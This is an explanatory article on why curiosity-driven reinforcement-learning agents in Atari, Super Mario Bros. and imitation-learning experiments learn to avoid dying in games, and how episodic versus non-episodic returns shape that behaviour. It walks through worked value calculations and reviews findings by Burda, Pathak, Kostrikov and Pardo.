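# Death avoidance and survival behaviour in curiosity-driven agents

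## How an agent can be trained on curiosity alone

A curiosity-driven agent is a program that learns to act by seeking out what it cannot yet predict. It is trained by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The reward usually comes from the task, such as the score of a video game. In experiments published in 2017 and 2018, researchers ignored the score and rewarded their agents only for novelty or surprise. Several of these agents learned to dodge enemies, keep a ball in play and prolong their games, although they received no reward for staying alive. The usual explanation is that dying sends an agent back to a familiar starting point, where it finds little that is new. How well this explanation holds depends on how the reward is calculated and on what the learning algorithm does when a game ends.

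### Reinforcement learning in one game

The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* illustrates the basic concepts. The player steers a figure through a maze of rooms, avoiding hazards such as moving skulls, and scores by collecting keys and opening doors. The *agent* is the program that plays the game. The *state* is the full situation at one moment, including where the figure and the skull are and which doors are open. An *action* is a joystick direction, with or without a button press, and the *policy* is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. After every action, the game moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, typically the change in score. Reward supplied by the environment or its designer is called *extrinsic reward*. These definitions follow *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018), a review of how researchers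 use the standard collection of Atari games. In practice, most agents work from the screen image, with the last few frames stacked to show the direction of motion.

An *episode* is one run of the game. It begins when the emulator returns the game to its initial configuration, called a *restart* or reset, and usually ends when the player loses the last life. The *end-of-episode signal* is a flag, often named "done" in the code, that marks the end of an episode for the learning algorithm.

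Training does not aim at the next reward but at the *return*, the discounted sum of all the rewards to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. Small differences in γ have large effects. With γ = 0.99, a reward delayed by a hundred steps keeps about 37 per cent of its weight, and one delayed by a thousand steps keeps less than a hundredth of one per cent. With γ = 0.999, the two rewards keep about 90 and 37 per cent. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), the agent chooses an action every fourth frame, and Atari games run at sixty frames a second, so a hundred steps last less than seven seconds. At γ = 0.99, a consequence of dying that arrives after a minute of play therefore carries almost no weight.

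The *value function* gives the expected return from a state if the agent keeps following its current policy. A ledge next to the key has a high value for an agent that reliably takes the key, and a low one for an agent that usually falls off. The game has too many states to list their values in a table, so a neural network estimates the values.

Burda and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which works roughly as follows. The agent plays for 128 steps. PPO then compares the return that followed each action with the value estimate for that state, and makes the action more likely if the return was higher. It uses the estimated value of the last state in place of any later rewards when it calculates the returns.

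### When the score is too rare to learn from

This procedure needs some reward to compare, and *Montezuma's Revenge* gives almost none at first. Burda and colleagues report that an agent pressing buttons at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. Until the agent finds the key, every return is zero, so no action looks better than another. Researchers call such extrinsic reward *sparse*.

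The common remedy is to add a second reward that arrives all the time. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) writes the sum as

$$r_t = r^e_t + \beta\, r^i_t,$$

where $r^e_t$ is the extrinsic reward, $r^i_t$ is a *curiosity bonus* that the agent computes for itself from novelty or prediction error, and β sets the weight of the bonus. (The literature also calls the bonus *intrinsic reward*.) The effect can be large. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, placed an agent in a 3-D maze where the only reward was a single point for finding a vest. With the vest 270 steps away, an agent without a bonus never learned to reach it, and the same algorithm with a bonus reached it every time. At 350 steps the agent with the bonus had a perfect score in 66 per cent of runs. The plots rest on three runs per method, so that is probably two runs out of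 three.

The technique has since spread to language models. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a bonus like the one Pathak and colleagues designed, to make the generated text more varied. *CDE* (2025) caps its bonus at a fixed fraction of the ordinary reward, so novelty cannot dominate training.

Other researchers have removed the extrinsic reward altogether, which leaves a *purely curiosity-driven agent*. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) is the main study of such agents and covers 54 environments. The motivation is partly practical, because designing a dense reward by hand for every environment does not scale, while environments without a reward function are plentiful. Earlier work had also found that agents with some curiosity-only training learned new tasks faster. The study also draws on developmental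 psychology, since infants seem to explore without a goal and acquire skills that turn out useful later.

This design is useful for studying death avoidance because it rules out the most obvious explanation, that the agent avoids dying to earn points. The experimenters still record the score, but the agent never receives it, so an agent that learns to jump over a skull must have learned to do so for some other reason.

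### Three ways to compute novelty

The idea predates the Atari experiments and goes back to *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991). *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) restates the scheme. A controller acts, a "world model" predicts the result, and the controller receives reward whenever the prediction is wrong. The model then learns from its error, so the same situation yields less reward the next time and the controller moves on, which Schmidhuber called boredom. He also saw that random parts of the world would never become boring, and he proposed rewarding the model's improvement instead of its error. With this reward, in a test world with 100 states and partly random responses, the model's error on the predictable responses fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. Most later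 work on games still used some form of plain prediction error, because improvement takes a lot of computation to measure.

**Visit counts.** The simplest bonus needs no prediction. Let $n(s)$ be the number of times the agent has visited state $s$, and pay

$$r^i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}.$$

The first visit earns a bonus of 1, the fourth 0.5, the hundredth 0.1 and the ten-thousandth 0.01. The bonus shrinks only because the visit count grows, so "new" here means rarely visited.

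Two screens of *Montezuma's Revenge* are almost never identical, because a skull has moved by a few pixels or the figure stands slightly further left. Exact counts of each screen would therefore stay near 1, and everything would keep looking new. Bellemare and colleagues introduced *pseudo-counts* in 2016 to solve this problem. They use a model that assigns each observation a probability. The more that probability rises after one more sighting, the less familiar the observation was.

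Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, give a small example with four possible observations. The predictor starts by giving each a probability of 1/4. One sighting raises an observation's probability to 2/5. After 96 sightings in a row the probability is 97/100, and another sighting raises it only to 98/101. In this example the pseudo-count is one more than the number of earlier sightings $N$, so the bonus is $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, which is 1 for the first sighting and about 0.1 for the ninety-seventh.

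**Forward-prediction error.** The second bonus measures how badly the agent predicts the result of its own action. Predicting raw pixels is a poor way to do this, because much of a picture can change without having anything to do with the agent. Pathak and colleagues use the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which would keep the error high for no good reason. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module therefore predicts a compressed description of the picture, and it learns that description as it goes:

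1. An encoder φ turns each state into a list of features, 288 numbers in the published version.
2. An *inverse model* receives the features of two successive states, $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$, and guesses which action $a_t$ led from one to the other. Training on this guess shapes the encoder. The position of the figure helps to identify the action, so it stays in the features; drifting leaves do not help, so the encoder has no reason to keep them.
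3. A *forward model* receives $\phi(s_t)$ and the action, and predicts the next features, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$.
4. The bonus is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features, times a scaling factor η:

$$r^i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\bigl\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \bigr\rVert^2$$

As an invented example, suppose there are only two features and η is 1. When the agent first walks through a door, the forward model predicts (0.2, 0.5) for the next room, but the actual features are (1.0, 0.5). The squared distance is 0.64, and the bonus is half that, 0.32. Some visits later, the model predicts (0.9, 0.5), and the bonus is 0.005. The bonus falls because the forward model is trained to reduce the same error that serves as the reward. Under this bonus, an experience counts as new when the model wrongly predicts the consequences of an action.

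An encoder can also be built without an inverse model. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues started from a more general quantity, the surprisal $-\log p(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t)$, where $x_t$ is the observation at step $t$. Surprisal is high when the model assigned the actual outcome a low probability. If the forecast is a bell curve (Gaussian) of fixed width, surprisal reduces to the same squared error, up to constants. The study compared several feature spaces. Raw pixels did badly everywhere. Features from a network with its weights frozen at their random starting values did surprisingly well, probably because a fixed target is easier to learn than one that shifts during training.

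**Random network distillation.** The third bonus drops the forecast of the future altogether. Burda and colleagues take a *target network* $f$ with random, frozen weights, which turns any observation into a list of numbers. The numbers mean nothing in particular. A second network, the *predictor* $\hat f$, trains on the observations that the agent collects and tries to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is the squared error on the newly reached state:

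$$r^i_t = \bigl\lVert \hat f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_{t+1}) \bigr\rVert^2$$

The predictor's error is low on screens similar to those in its training data and high when the agent first sees a new room. A screen therefore counts as new if it is unlike what the agent has observed before, regardless of which action led to it.

Prediction error can measure novelty only if the predictor does not learn to copy the target on every possible input, since nothing would then count as new. Burda and colleagues tested this by training predictors on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The error on unseen images of that other digit was high when the training data contained few examples of it, and fell as its share of the data grew. At least in this test, ordinary training did not generalise well enough to make the error useless as a measure of novelty.

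With all three bonuses, the reward changes during training. A door in *Montezuma's Revenge* gives the same points in every episode, but the bonus for entering the same room shrinks with each visit. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires a good bonus to fade to zero once the agent understands the local dynamics. Randomness in the game can prevent that, especially when the bonus is based on forward prediction. Both studies by Burda and colleagues also divide the bonus by a running estimate of how much its returns vary. This partly cancels any fading that affects every room equally, so the agent responds mostly to the difference between familiar and less familiar places.

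The counts and the networks also carry over from one episode to the next, so a room that was familiar before a restart is still familiar after it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* separately groups some other methods as episodic bonuses, which reward states that are new within the current episode.

### Three things "death" can mean

In discussions of these agents, *death* refers to three different events, and confusing them leads to faulty arguments about survival.

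The mildest form of death is losing a life. When the character in *Montezuma's Revenge* touches a skull, it loses a life and the same game continues. Some researchers ended the training episode at every lost life. This can teach an agent to avoid losing lives, but Machado and colleagues note that it can also harm the agent's performance. They recommend ending an episode only at "game over", and Burda and colleagues follow that rule.

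The word "death" on its own is best kept for the loss of the last life, which ends the episode and restarts the game. Not every episode ends in death. Burda and colleagues cut each game off after 18,000 frames, or five minutes of play, and in the maze of Pathak and colleagues an episode also ended when the agent found the vest.

The third sense is the permanent end of the agent, which happens when someone deletes the trained networks or never runs them again. Nothing that happens inside *Montezuma's Revenge* can cause this. Most of the runs in the random-network study lasted 1.97 billion frames, spread over 128 parallel copies of the game, and a game over in one copy did not interrupt the others. An episode lasted at most 18,000 frames, so a single agent played more than 100,000 episodes in each of these runs, and its networks kept learning throughout.

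A game over can change how the return is calculated. An *episodic return* stops at death, so it excludes later rewards. A *non-episodic return* continues through death into the next run, with the first room of the new game as the next state. In both cases the policy and the predictor carry over intact, including what the predictor has learned about that first room.

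## Two ways that training makes staying alive pay

The choice between an episodic and a non-episodic return determines what the agent loses by dying. An agent can learn to avoid skulls under either rule, but for different reasons. With an episodic return, the bonus stops at death, so the agent gains by staying alive however novel the restart would be. With a non-episodic return, it gains by staying alive only if the restart is less novel than carrying on.

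### What a death is worth

Consider a step on which the agent either survives or dies. Surviving earns a bonus $b_{\text{live}}$ and leads to a state $s'$. Dying earns a bonus $b_{\text{die}}$ and leads, after the restart, to the start state $s_0$. With $V$ as the value function, surviving is worth

$$b_{\text{live}} + \gamma V(s')$$

under both rules. Dying is worth $b_{\text{die}}$ under the episodic rule and $b_{\text{die}} + \gamma V(s_0)$ under the non-episodic rule. Subtraction gives the cost of a death:

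$$C_{\text{episodic}} = (b_{\text{live}} - b_{\text{die}}) + \gamma V(s')$$

$$C_{\text{non-episodic}} = (b_{\text{live}} - b_{\text{die}}) + \gamma\,[V(s') - V(s_0)]$$

The bonuses for the step itself are usually small compared with the values, which sum the bonuses from many later steps. (A fatal step can occasionally earn a large bonus, which matters for agents drawn to danger.) Ignoring the bonuses for the step itself leaves roughly $V(s')$ under the episodic rule and $V(s') - V(s_0)$ under the non-episodic rule.

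Visit counts, forward-prediction error and random network distillation all give bonuses that are never negative. $V(s')$ is therefore positive whenever the agent expects any further bonus, so under the episodic rule death always loses the agent future reward. This effect doesn't depend on novelty. A fixed reward of 0.05 a step would also give the agent a reason to survive, while a fixed penalty of 0.05 a step would give it a reason to die quickly and end the penalties.

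Under the non-episodic rule, adding a constant $c$ to every reward does not change the incentive to survive, because it raises both $V(s')$ and $V(s_0)$ by $c/(1-\gamma)$ and leaves the difference between them unchanged. The agent avoids death if continuing has a higher value than returning to the start, is indifferent if the two values are equal, and gains by dying if returning to the start has the higher value.

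### A worked example

Suppose that the bonus is 0.5 a step in new territory and 0.05 a step in known territory, and that new territory lies 100 steps from the start. The agent has just arrived there. To keep the sums simple, let the bonuses stay fixed and let the agent explore indefinitely if it survives. At γ = 0.99, carrying on is worth

$$\frac{0.5}{1-0.99} = 50,$$

and restarting is worth

$$0.05 \times \frac{1-0.99^{100}}{1-0.99} + 0.99^{100} \times 50 \approx 3.2 + 18.3 = 21.5.$$

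The hundred dull steps contribute about 3.2, and the 50 that follows them is discounted to 18.3. Death therefore reduces the return by about 28.5 under the non-episodic rule and by the full 50 under the episodic rule. The table repeats the calculation for γ = 0.999 and for a later stage of training, when every step gives a reward of 0.05 wherever the agent is.

| Situation | γ | Carrying on | Restarting | Cost of death, non-episodic | Cost of death, episodic |
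|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In new territory | 0.99 | 50 | 21.5 | 28.5 | 50 |
| In new territory | 0.999 | 500 | 457 | 43 | 500 |
| Everything familiar | 0.99 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Everything familiar | 0.999 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

For new territory $k$ steps from the start, the non-episodic cost has a compact form:

$$V(s') - V(s_0) = (b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{known}})\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

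As γ approaches 1, the loss from a non-episodic death rises towards $k\,(b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{known}})$, which is 45 in the example. This upper limit is the bonus the agent gives up by spending 100 steps on the way back. The loss from an episodic death has no upper limit. A non-episodic death loses the agent 57 per cent of the value of carrying on at γ = 0.99, but less than 9 per cent at γ = 0.999.

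The absolute figures matter little in practice. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues scaled the bonus and also rescaled the *advantages* (the gaps between the returns and the value estimates) within each batch of experience. A death's effect on training therefore depends on how much it stands out from everything else in the same batch.

The assumption that the agent can explore indefinitely is optimistic, especially early in training. If the agent has a 2 per cent chance of dying on every step in new territory, carrying on is worth only about 17 under the episodic rule, so the agent loses about 17 by dying. Under the non-episodic rule it loses about 13. The two losses are much closer for an unskilled agent than for a skilled one, because an unskilled agent has less future reward to lose. As the agent improves, the loss rises towards 50 under the episodic rule and 28.5 under the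 non-episodic rule.

### Where the two mechanisms come apart

Both rules favour survival in new territory far from the start, so a video of an agent avoiding a skull there cannot show which mechanism is at work, though behaviour in other situations can.

In a world that the agent has thoroughly explored, the reward that an episodic agent loses by dying falls from 50 to 5 in the example, but rescaling the rewards can make a small remaining bonus large again. An episodic agent should therefore keep avoiding death in a game with no surprises left, while a non-episodic agent should become indifferent to it.

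Deaths close to the start also help test the restart explanation. If new territory is ten steps from the start, a non-episodic agent with γ = 0.99 loses only about 4.3 by dying, while an episodic agent still loses 50. A non-episodic agent that dies on the first screen loses nothing, since it returns to where it was. If new territory is 100 steps away, the same death loses an episodic agent 21.5. Agents becoming more careful as they get further from the start would support the restart explanation, but not decisively, because the episodic value of carrying on also rises as the agent nears new territory.

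The clearest test is to replace the curiosity bonus with a constant. If the agent still learns to survive, novelty cannot be the reason. Another way to test the role of novelty is to keep the curiosity bonus but restart the agent in an unfamiliar place, so that dying no longer returns it to familiar surroundings.

### Why Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal

The large-scale study discusses this problem under the heading "Death is not the end". Burda and colleagues wanted to know what curiosity alone could achieve, and they argued that the end-of-episode signal often leaks information about the true reward. In many games, dying is a sign of bad play, so an algorithm that receives this signal and counts all later rewards as zero gets information about how to score, even if it never sees the score.

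Their example is an artificial reward of +1 for every step alive and 0 on death. In some Atari games, including *Breakout*, an agent can reach a high score with this reward alone by maximising the length of the episode. At γ = 0.99, an endless stream of these rewards is worth 100, compared with 0 for death. They note that with negative rewards, the agent will instead try to end the episode as quickly as possible.

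"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" therefore removed the end-of-game signal. Returns also counted rewards expected after a game ended, which the value function estimated. Death then became an ordinary transition, "to be avoided only if it is boring". The paper reports that its agents did avoid dying, and attributes this to death sending them back to the start of the game, which they already knew well.

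Burda and colleagues left the signal out of all their curiosity-only runs, which rules out the episodic mechanism as the cause of survival in those runs. This is the study's main contribution to the question. However, the results do not show how much more careful the agents would have been with the signal, and the study did not vary the restart to see whether the behaviour changed. The restart explanation fits the arithmetic above, but it began as an interpretation of what the agents did, and removing the signal does not by itself establish it.

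Burda and colleagues add that earlier experiments without extrinsic reward had neglected this issue. That makes earlier reports of curious agents surviving harder to interpret, including the 2017 work on *Super Mario Bros.* by Pathak and colleagues. If an algorithm cuts off the return at death, any positive reward also favours survival, which may explain some of the agents' skill.

In a few side experiments, the researchers combined the bonus with the game score and put the signal back. Their paper on random network distillation explains why they treated the score differently.

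### Bold and cautious explorers in *Montezuma's Revenge*

In that paper, Burda and colleagues defend the non-episodic return with a story about a player called Alice, who is attempting a tricky manoeuvre to reach what she suspects is a secret room. She will probably fail and get a game over, but success would richly reward her curiosity. If Alice were an episodic learner, her return after a game over would be exactly zero, which might make her far too cautious. In reality, a game over only means that she has to replay the opening, which she already knows.

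To see how much difference this can make, suppose γ is 0.99. The room where Alice stands still gives a reward of 0.1 a step, so staying there is worth 10, while the secret room would be worth 50. If she has to restart, she replays the opening, which takes 100 steps at 0.05 each, and then returns to the room worth 10, so restarting is worth about 6.8. The manoeuvre is worth trying under the episodic rule only if it succeeds more than 20 per cent of the time, but under the non-episodic rule a little over 7 per cent is enough. Alice still prefers to survive under the non-episodic rule, but she accepts much worse odds to reach something new.

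To test whether this helps exploration, Burda and colleagues first trained agents on *Montezuma's Revenge* with the random-network bonus alone and compared episodic with non-episodic returns. The non-episodic agents had a higher mean score per episode and found more rooms over the whole training run. They found more rooms with γ = 0.999 than with γ = 0.99, and one run found 21 of the 24 rooms in the first level. Four of the five runs in that setting reached a best score of 6,700.

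The score did not climb steadily. An agent needs the key to open a door and reach new rooms, so it collects some points on the way, but it has no reason to repeat those actions once they become routine. This is expected of an agent driven by novelty rather than the score.

The direction of the result supports the Alice argument, but the evidence is weaker than the count of 21 rooms suggests. Each setting had five runs, and the researchers warn that single choices, such as going left or right out of the first room, dominate the results on this game and produce many outliers. They also describe the effect of the discount factor inconsistently. The section on pure exploration reports more rooms at γ = 0.999, but a later section calls the difference insignificant. More importantly, they measured rooms and points but not deaths. Non-episodic agents explored more, which is consistent with their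 taking more risks, but the experiment does not show how often or where either kind of agent died.

The gap narrowed once the agents also received the game score. With γ = 0.99 for both kinds of reward, a non-episodic bonus still led to more rooms than an episodic one, but the mean scores were similar. Burda and colleagues suggest that the score helps to preserve useful behaviour that a purely curious agent would drop. Raising the bonus's discount factor to 0.999 made exploration worse, while raising the score's discount factor to 0.999 helped a lot.

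In all of these combined runs, the return from the game score was still episodic. Burda and colleagues point out that if it were non-episodic, an agent could find a reward near the start, deliberately end the game, and collect the reward again. Suppose a point lies 20 steps from the start. At γ = 0.99, collecting it over and over is worth about 4.5, whereas a single point 200 steps further on is worth about 0.13. Here $V(s_0)$ exceeds $V(s')$, so dying gives the higher return. A curiosity bonus resists this exploit because it shrinks with repetition.

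The researchers combined both rules in one agent by using the fact that returns add up. The network has two value outputs, $V_E$ for the score and $V_I$ for the bonus, and the agent acts on their sum, $V = V_E + V_I$. Training ends the score's return at death but lets the bonus's return continue. Such an agent can have two separate reasons to avoid the same skull. After a game over, it loses all the points it could still have earned in the episode, and it has to walk back through familiar rooms.

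### Survival without novelty in imitation learning

Researchers have in effect run the constant-bonus test in *imitation learning*, another branch of machine learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of from a given reward. One popular method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a second network, called a *discriminator*, to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. The discriminator's output $D$ lies between 0 and 1, and the agent gets more reward when its behaviour is more like the expert's.

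Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, noticed that the exact formula for this reward strongly affects the agent's behaviour. One common version, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, while another, $\log D$, is never positive. Implementations usually treat all reward after the end of an episode as zero, often unintentionally. The positive version therefore gives the agent an incentive to stay in the episode, however badly it imitates, and the negative version gives it an incentive to leave.

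Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrate this in a small world with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A detour returns from state 2 to state 1 once before following the same route. The step back earns nothing, since the expert never takes it, but each step from 1 to 2 earns about 0.3 and the step to the goal earns 0.477. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route is worth about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06, so the agent gains by delaying even though the discriminator has judged every step correctly. For the expert's route to win, the reward for the step from 1 to 2 would have to be less than about 2 per cent of the reward for reaching the goal.

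The most informative experiment used *Hopper*, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling over. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state and action, so the agent had no expert recordings or learned reward, only the same positive reward at each step. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Hopper's own scoring includes a bonus for staying upright, so the score partly measures survival. Even so, the result shows that an agent can learn survival skills from just a positive reward and a return cut off at the end of an episode, without any reward for novelty.

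Training can also bias an agent towards ending the episode. A related method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), uses the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which can be positive or negative. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly learn to finish the episode early to avoid further penalties, instead of imitating the expert. A change in the sign of the average reward can thus be enough to switch the same agent's incentive from dying to surviving during training.

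A survival bias is harmful when the task is to finish quickly. On two tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to reach or push a block in as few steps as possible, the always-positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by adding an artificial state that follows the end of every episode and repeats forever. The discriminator learns a reward for that state from the expert's recordings and the agent's own, instead of assuming zero reward after an episode ends. Finishing then becomes attractive only if the expert tends to finish. Jena (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calls the two distortions *survival bias* and *termination bias* and proposes a different reward function to remove both.

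None of these agents was curious, so the results don't measure how strongly a restart deters a curious one. They do show that the episodic mechanism can produce survival behaviour by itself, so an experiment on curiosity has to exclude it.

### When the clock ends the game

An episode can also end because time runs out, and then it is less obvious what the return should include. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, separate endings that belong to the task, such as a robot's fall, from time limits that the experimenter imposes to give the agent more varied experience. For the experimenter's limits they recommend the target

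$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ends the episode} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including when time runs out} \end{cases}$$

where $y$ is the value that the learning algorithm moves its estimate towards. After a time-out, the algorithm adds the value of the state that the agent had just reached, as though play had continued. This differs from a non-episodic return, which adds the value of the next episode's start. Pardo and colleagues stress that under their method the agent never experiences a transition into the next episode.

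In the worked example, a time-out in new territory would have a value of 0 if the algorithm cuts the return there, 21.5 if it carries the return through the restart, and 50 if it proceeds as if the time-out had not happened. An algorithm that never receives an end-of-episode signal cannot tell a time-out from a death, and both lead to the first screen. Pardo and colleagues note that agents rarely reach the five-minute limit common in Atari experiments. But an agent that has learned to prolong its games will reach it more often.

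Pardo and colleagues' experiments used extrinsic reward, and they show that whether an agent learns to survive depends closely on how training treats the end of an episode. They trained Hopper on episodes of only 200 steps. With the recommended target, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. They trained other agents to maximize reward within 300 steps and let them observe the time remaining. These agents learned to throw themselves forward just before the limit, which the paper calls a "photo finish". Falling did not reduce their total reward, because no later reward counted. An agent that could not observe the time remaining, trained with γ = 1, learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying alive.

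A small traffic problem shows the same effect with explicit risks. A car waits in a slow queue and earns a reward only if it reaches an exit nine places ahead before time runs out. On each turn it can stay in the queue, with a 50 per cent chance of moving up a place, or overtake, with an 80 per cent chance of moving up and a 10 per cent chance of a fatal collision. The agent with a clock learned to adjust its risk-taking to the time left and the distance to the exit. As in the Alice argument, its willingness to risk a crash depended on what it stood to lose, but here that depended on the clock rather than the restart.

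### What exploration software does by default

Software libraries for training curious agents differ in how they treat the end of an episode. Unity's *Added Reward Providers for Torch (#4280)*, an older change to the code of its ML-Agents toolkit, sets the value after an ending to zero for ordinary rewards but not for the curiosity bonus, which has a setting called `ignore_done` turned on. According to a comment in the code, this setting makes the return include the rewards of the next episode, to counter "the positive bias in rewards with no natural end". Another comment refers to reducing the "survivor bonus" when using curiosity or GAIL, so the programmers evidently saw the same problem in both.

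The documentation for DI-engine, an open-source reinforcement learning library, explains why a non-episodic return improves exploration, but states that the library's version of random network distillation omits it "for simplicity", along with the two value outputs and the separate discount factors. Training a curious agent with that version brings back the episodic survival bonus.

*RLeXplore*, which presents a common framework for intrinsic rewards, says more generally that researchers have not explored implementation details enough and have no standard for them. One such detail, how the code handles the end of an episode, is decisive for death avoidance. Two agents that both use random network distillation on the same game can learn to dodge the same skull for different reasons, and only by checking that code can we tell which reason applies.

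## What curious agents did in Mario, Breakout and Pong

The best-known cases of curious agents staying alive come from two studies that probably treated the end of an episode differently. Burda and colleagues let returns continue through death in their 2018 experiments on 54 environments. When Pathak and colleagues trained an agent to play *Super Mario Bros.* in 2017, they most likely cut returns off at death, which would have given the agent a reason to survive unrelated to novelty.

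### Mario in 2017

In *Super Mario Bros.* the player runs and jumps from left to right past enemies, pipes and pits. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level with their forward-prediction bonus as the only reward. The agent saw a small greyscale image of the screen and chose among 14 button combinations, holding each choice for six frames during training. Long jumps were hard to discover because clearing a tall pipe or a wide gap could require choosing the same action 12 times in a row.

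The agent learned to cross more than 30 per cent of the level and to dodge and kill enemies on the way. The evidence for the dodging and killing is a video, without a count. The paper's figures measure distance, which varied widely between tests. On Level 1 the agent covered 711 on average, but it got past 200 in only half of the tests and past 600 in about 36 per cent. The distances also don't show whether the agent died or got stuck against a pipe.

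Pathak and colleagues offer their explanation only as "one possible reason". An agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game, and the bonus there soon runs out. To keep earning it, the agent has to get past the enemies to places it has not seen. This differs slightly from the restart explanation because it depends on what lies beyond the enemy and not on what the agent meets after dying. It would apply with either an episodic or a non-episodic return.

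Pathak and colleagues do not specify which kind of return the agent had. The closest hint is their description of a pit 38 per cent of the way through the level, which the agent can cross only with a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. They write that an agent that falls in dies and receives "no further rewards from the environment". That would naturally describe an episodic return, but the wording is loose, since this agent never received any reward from the environment.

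In the notes to their published program, Pathak and colleagues say that they based its learning algorithm on universe-starter-agent, a public example from OpenAI. That example's training file, *a3c.py*, processes the agent's experience in short stretches. At the end of a stretch, it normally adds the estimated value of the last state to the rewards, but if the episode has ended, it adds zero. Unless Pathak and colleagues rewrote those lines, their agent had an episodic return. The file also adds zero when an episode reaches its time limit, so running out of time would have reduced the agent's return as much as being caught by an enemy.

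In a 2018 post on random network distillation, OpenAI describes a bug in its program that made the returns from the game score continue through death. The researchers found it only because the value estimates for the score looked "suspiciously periodic".

One control experiment in the 2017 paper comes close to testing whether agents need curiosity to learn to avoid enemies. Pathak and colleagues replaced the curiosity bonus with random noise to check whether any fluctuating reward would work as well. None of the agents that received noise reached the goal. But the test took place in the 3-D maze, which has no enemies and where an episode ends only when the agent finds the vest or after 2,100 steps. In *Mario*, noise that is positive on average could have tested this in the same way as a constant bonus. If an agent rewarded with it had learned to dodge enemies, curiosity would not have been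 necessary for that skill.

Pathak and colleagues also moved the agent from Level 1 to later levels, still with curiosity as the only reward. The table gives the mean distance it covered.

| Level | Level 1 agent, no further training | Level 1 agent, further training on this level | New agent, same amount of training on this level | New agent, longer training on this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
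| 2 | 32 | 466 | 400 | 456 |
| 3 | 319 | 98 | 12 | 42 |

On Level 3, which has different enemies and a different layout, the Level 1 agent went much further than agents trained there from the start. It had evidently learned something more general than a sequence of button presses. It did badly on Level 2 at first, probably because that level looks darker, but recovered with practice. Pathak and colleagues suggest that new agents struggle on Level 2 because learning to move, jump and kill enemies is more dangerous there than on Level 1.

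Further training on Level 3 made the agent worse. It could not get past a certain point, and it had already learned everything before that point, so the bonus fell almost to zero. Its general competence then slowly declined, despite whatever it had learned about staying alive. Pathak and colleagues compare this decline to boredom.

### Fifty-four environments

The 2018 study removed the likely confound by withholding both the score and the end-of-episode signal from agents in the curiosity-only runs. It covered 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a version of *Pong* in which the agent controls both paddles, two simulated-robot tasks and two versions of a 3-D maze. In the Atari games, each agent learned from 128 copies of the game at once, and most of the published curves average three runs with different random seeds.

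Burda and colleagues first compared four methods of describing the screen to the prediction network, using eight Atari games and *Mario*. They then ran the whole Atari set with two of these methods. *Random features* came from a frozen random network, and *inverse-dynamics features* came from an inverse model like the one in the 2017 agent.

Scores rose during training in most games. According to the main text, agents with inverse-dynamics features scored more than a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70 per cent. The caption to the full set of curves in the appendix gives about 71 and 67 per cent, for "the majority of the training process". The difference is about two games out of 48 in each case, and may reflect different ways of counting.

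Beating random play is also a weak test, and in some games the curious agent scored worse than random play. Burda and colleagues name *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, and say that some agents seem to minimise the score. They suggest that the score may have little to do with what the agent finds novel, or that the agent may explore inefficiently.

These games are not necessarily evidence against death avoidance, because score does not measure survival. *Ice Hockey* is a timed match, so the agent cannot die in it. *Atlantis*, in which the player shoots down ships to defend a city, is harder to interpret because losing the city ends the game. A low score there might mean that the agent lost the city sooner or that it rarely hit a ship.

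OpenAI reports that the curious agent played *Bowling* better than agents trained directly on the score. Its researchers think the agent was attracted to the scoreboard, which flashes in a hard-to-predict way after a strike. *Bowling* has no deaths, so a rise in a curious agent's score doesn't always come from better survival.

### Breakout and the wall of bricks

In *Breakout* the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Each brick the ball hits disappears and gives points. The player loses a life by missing the ball, and after the last life the game starts again with a complete wall.

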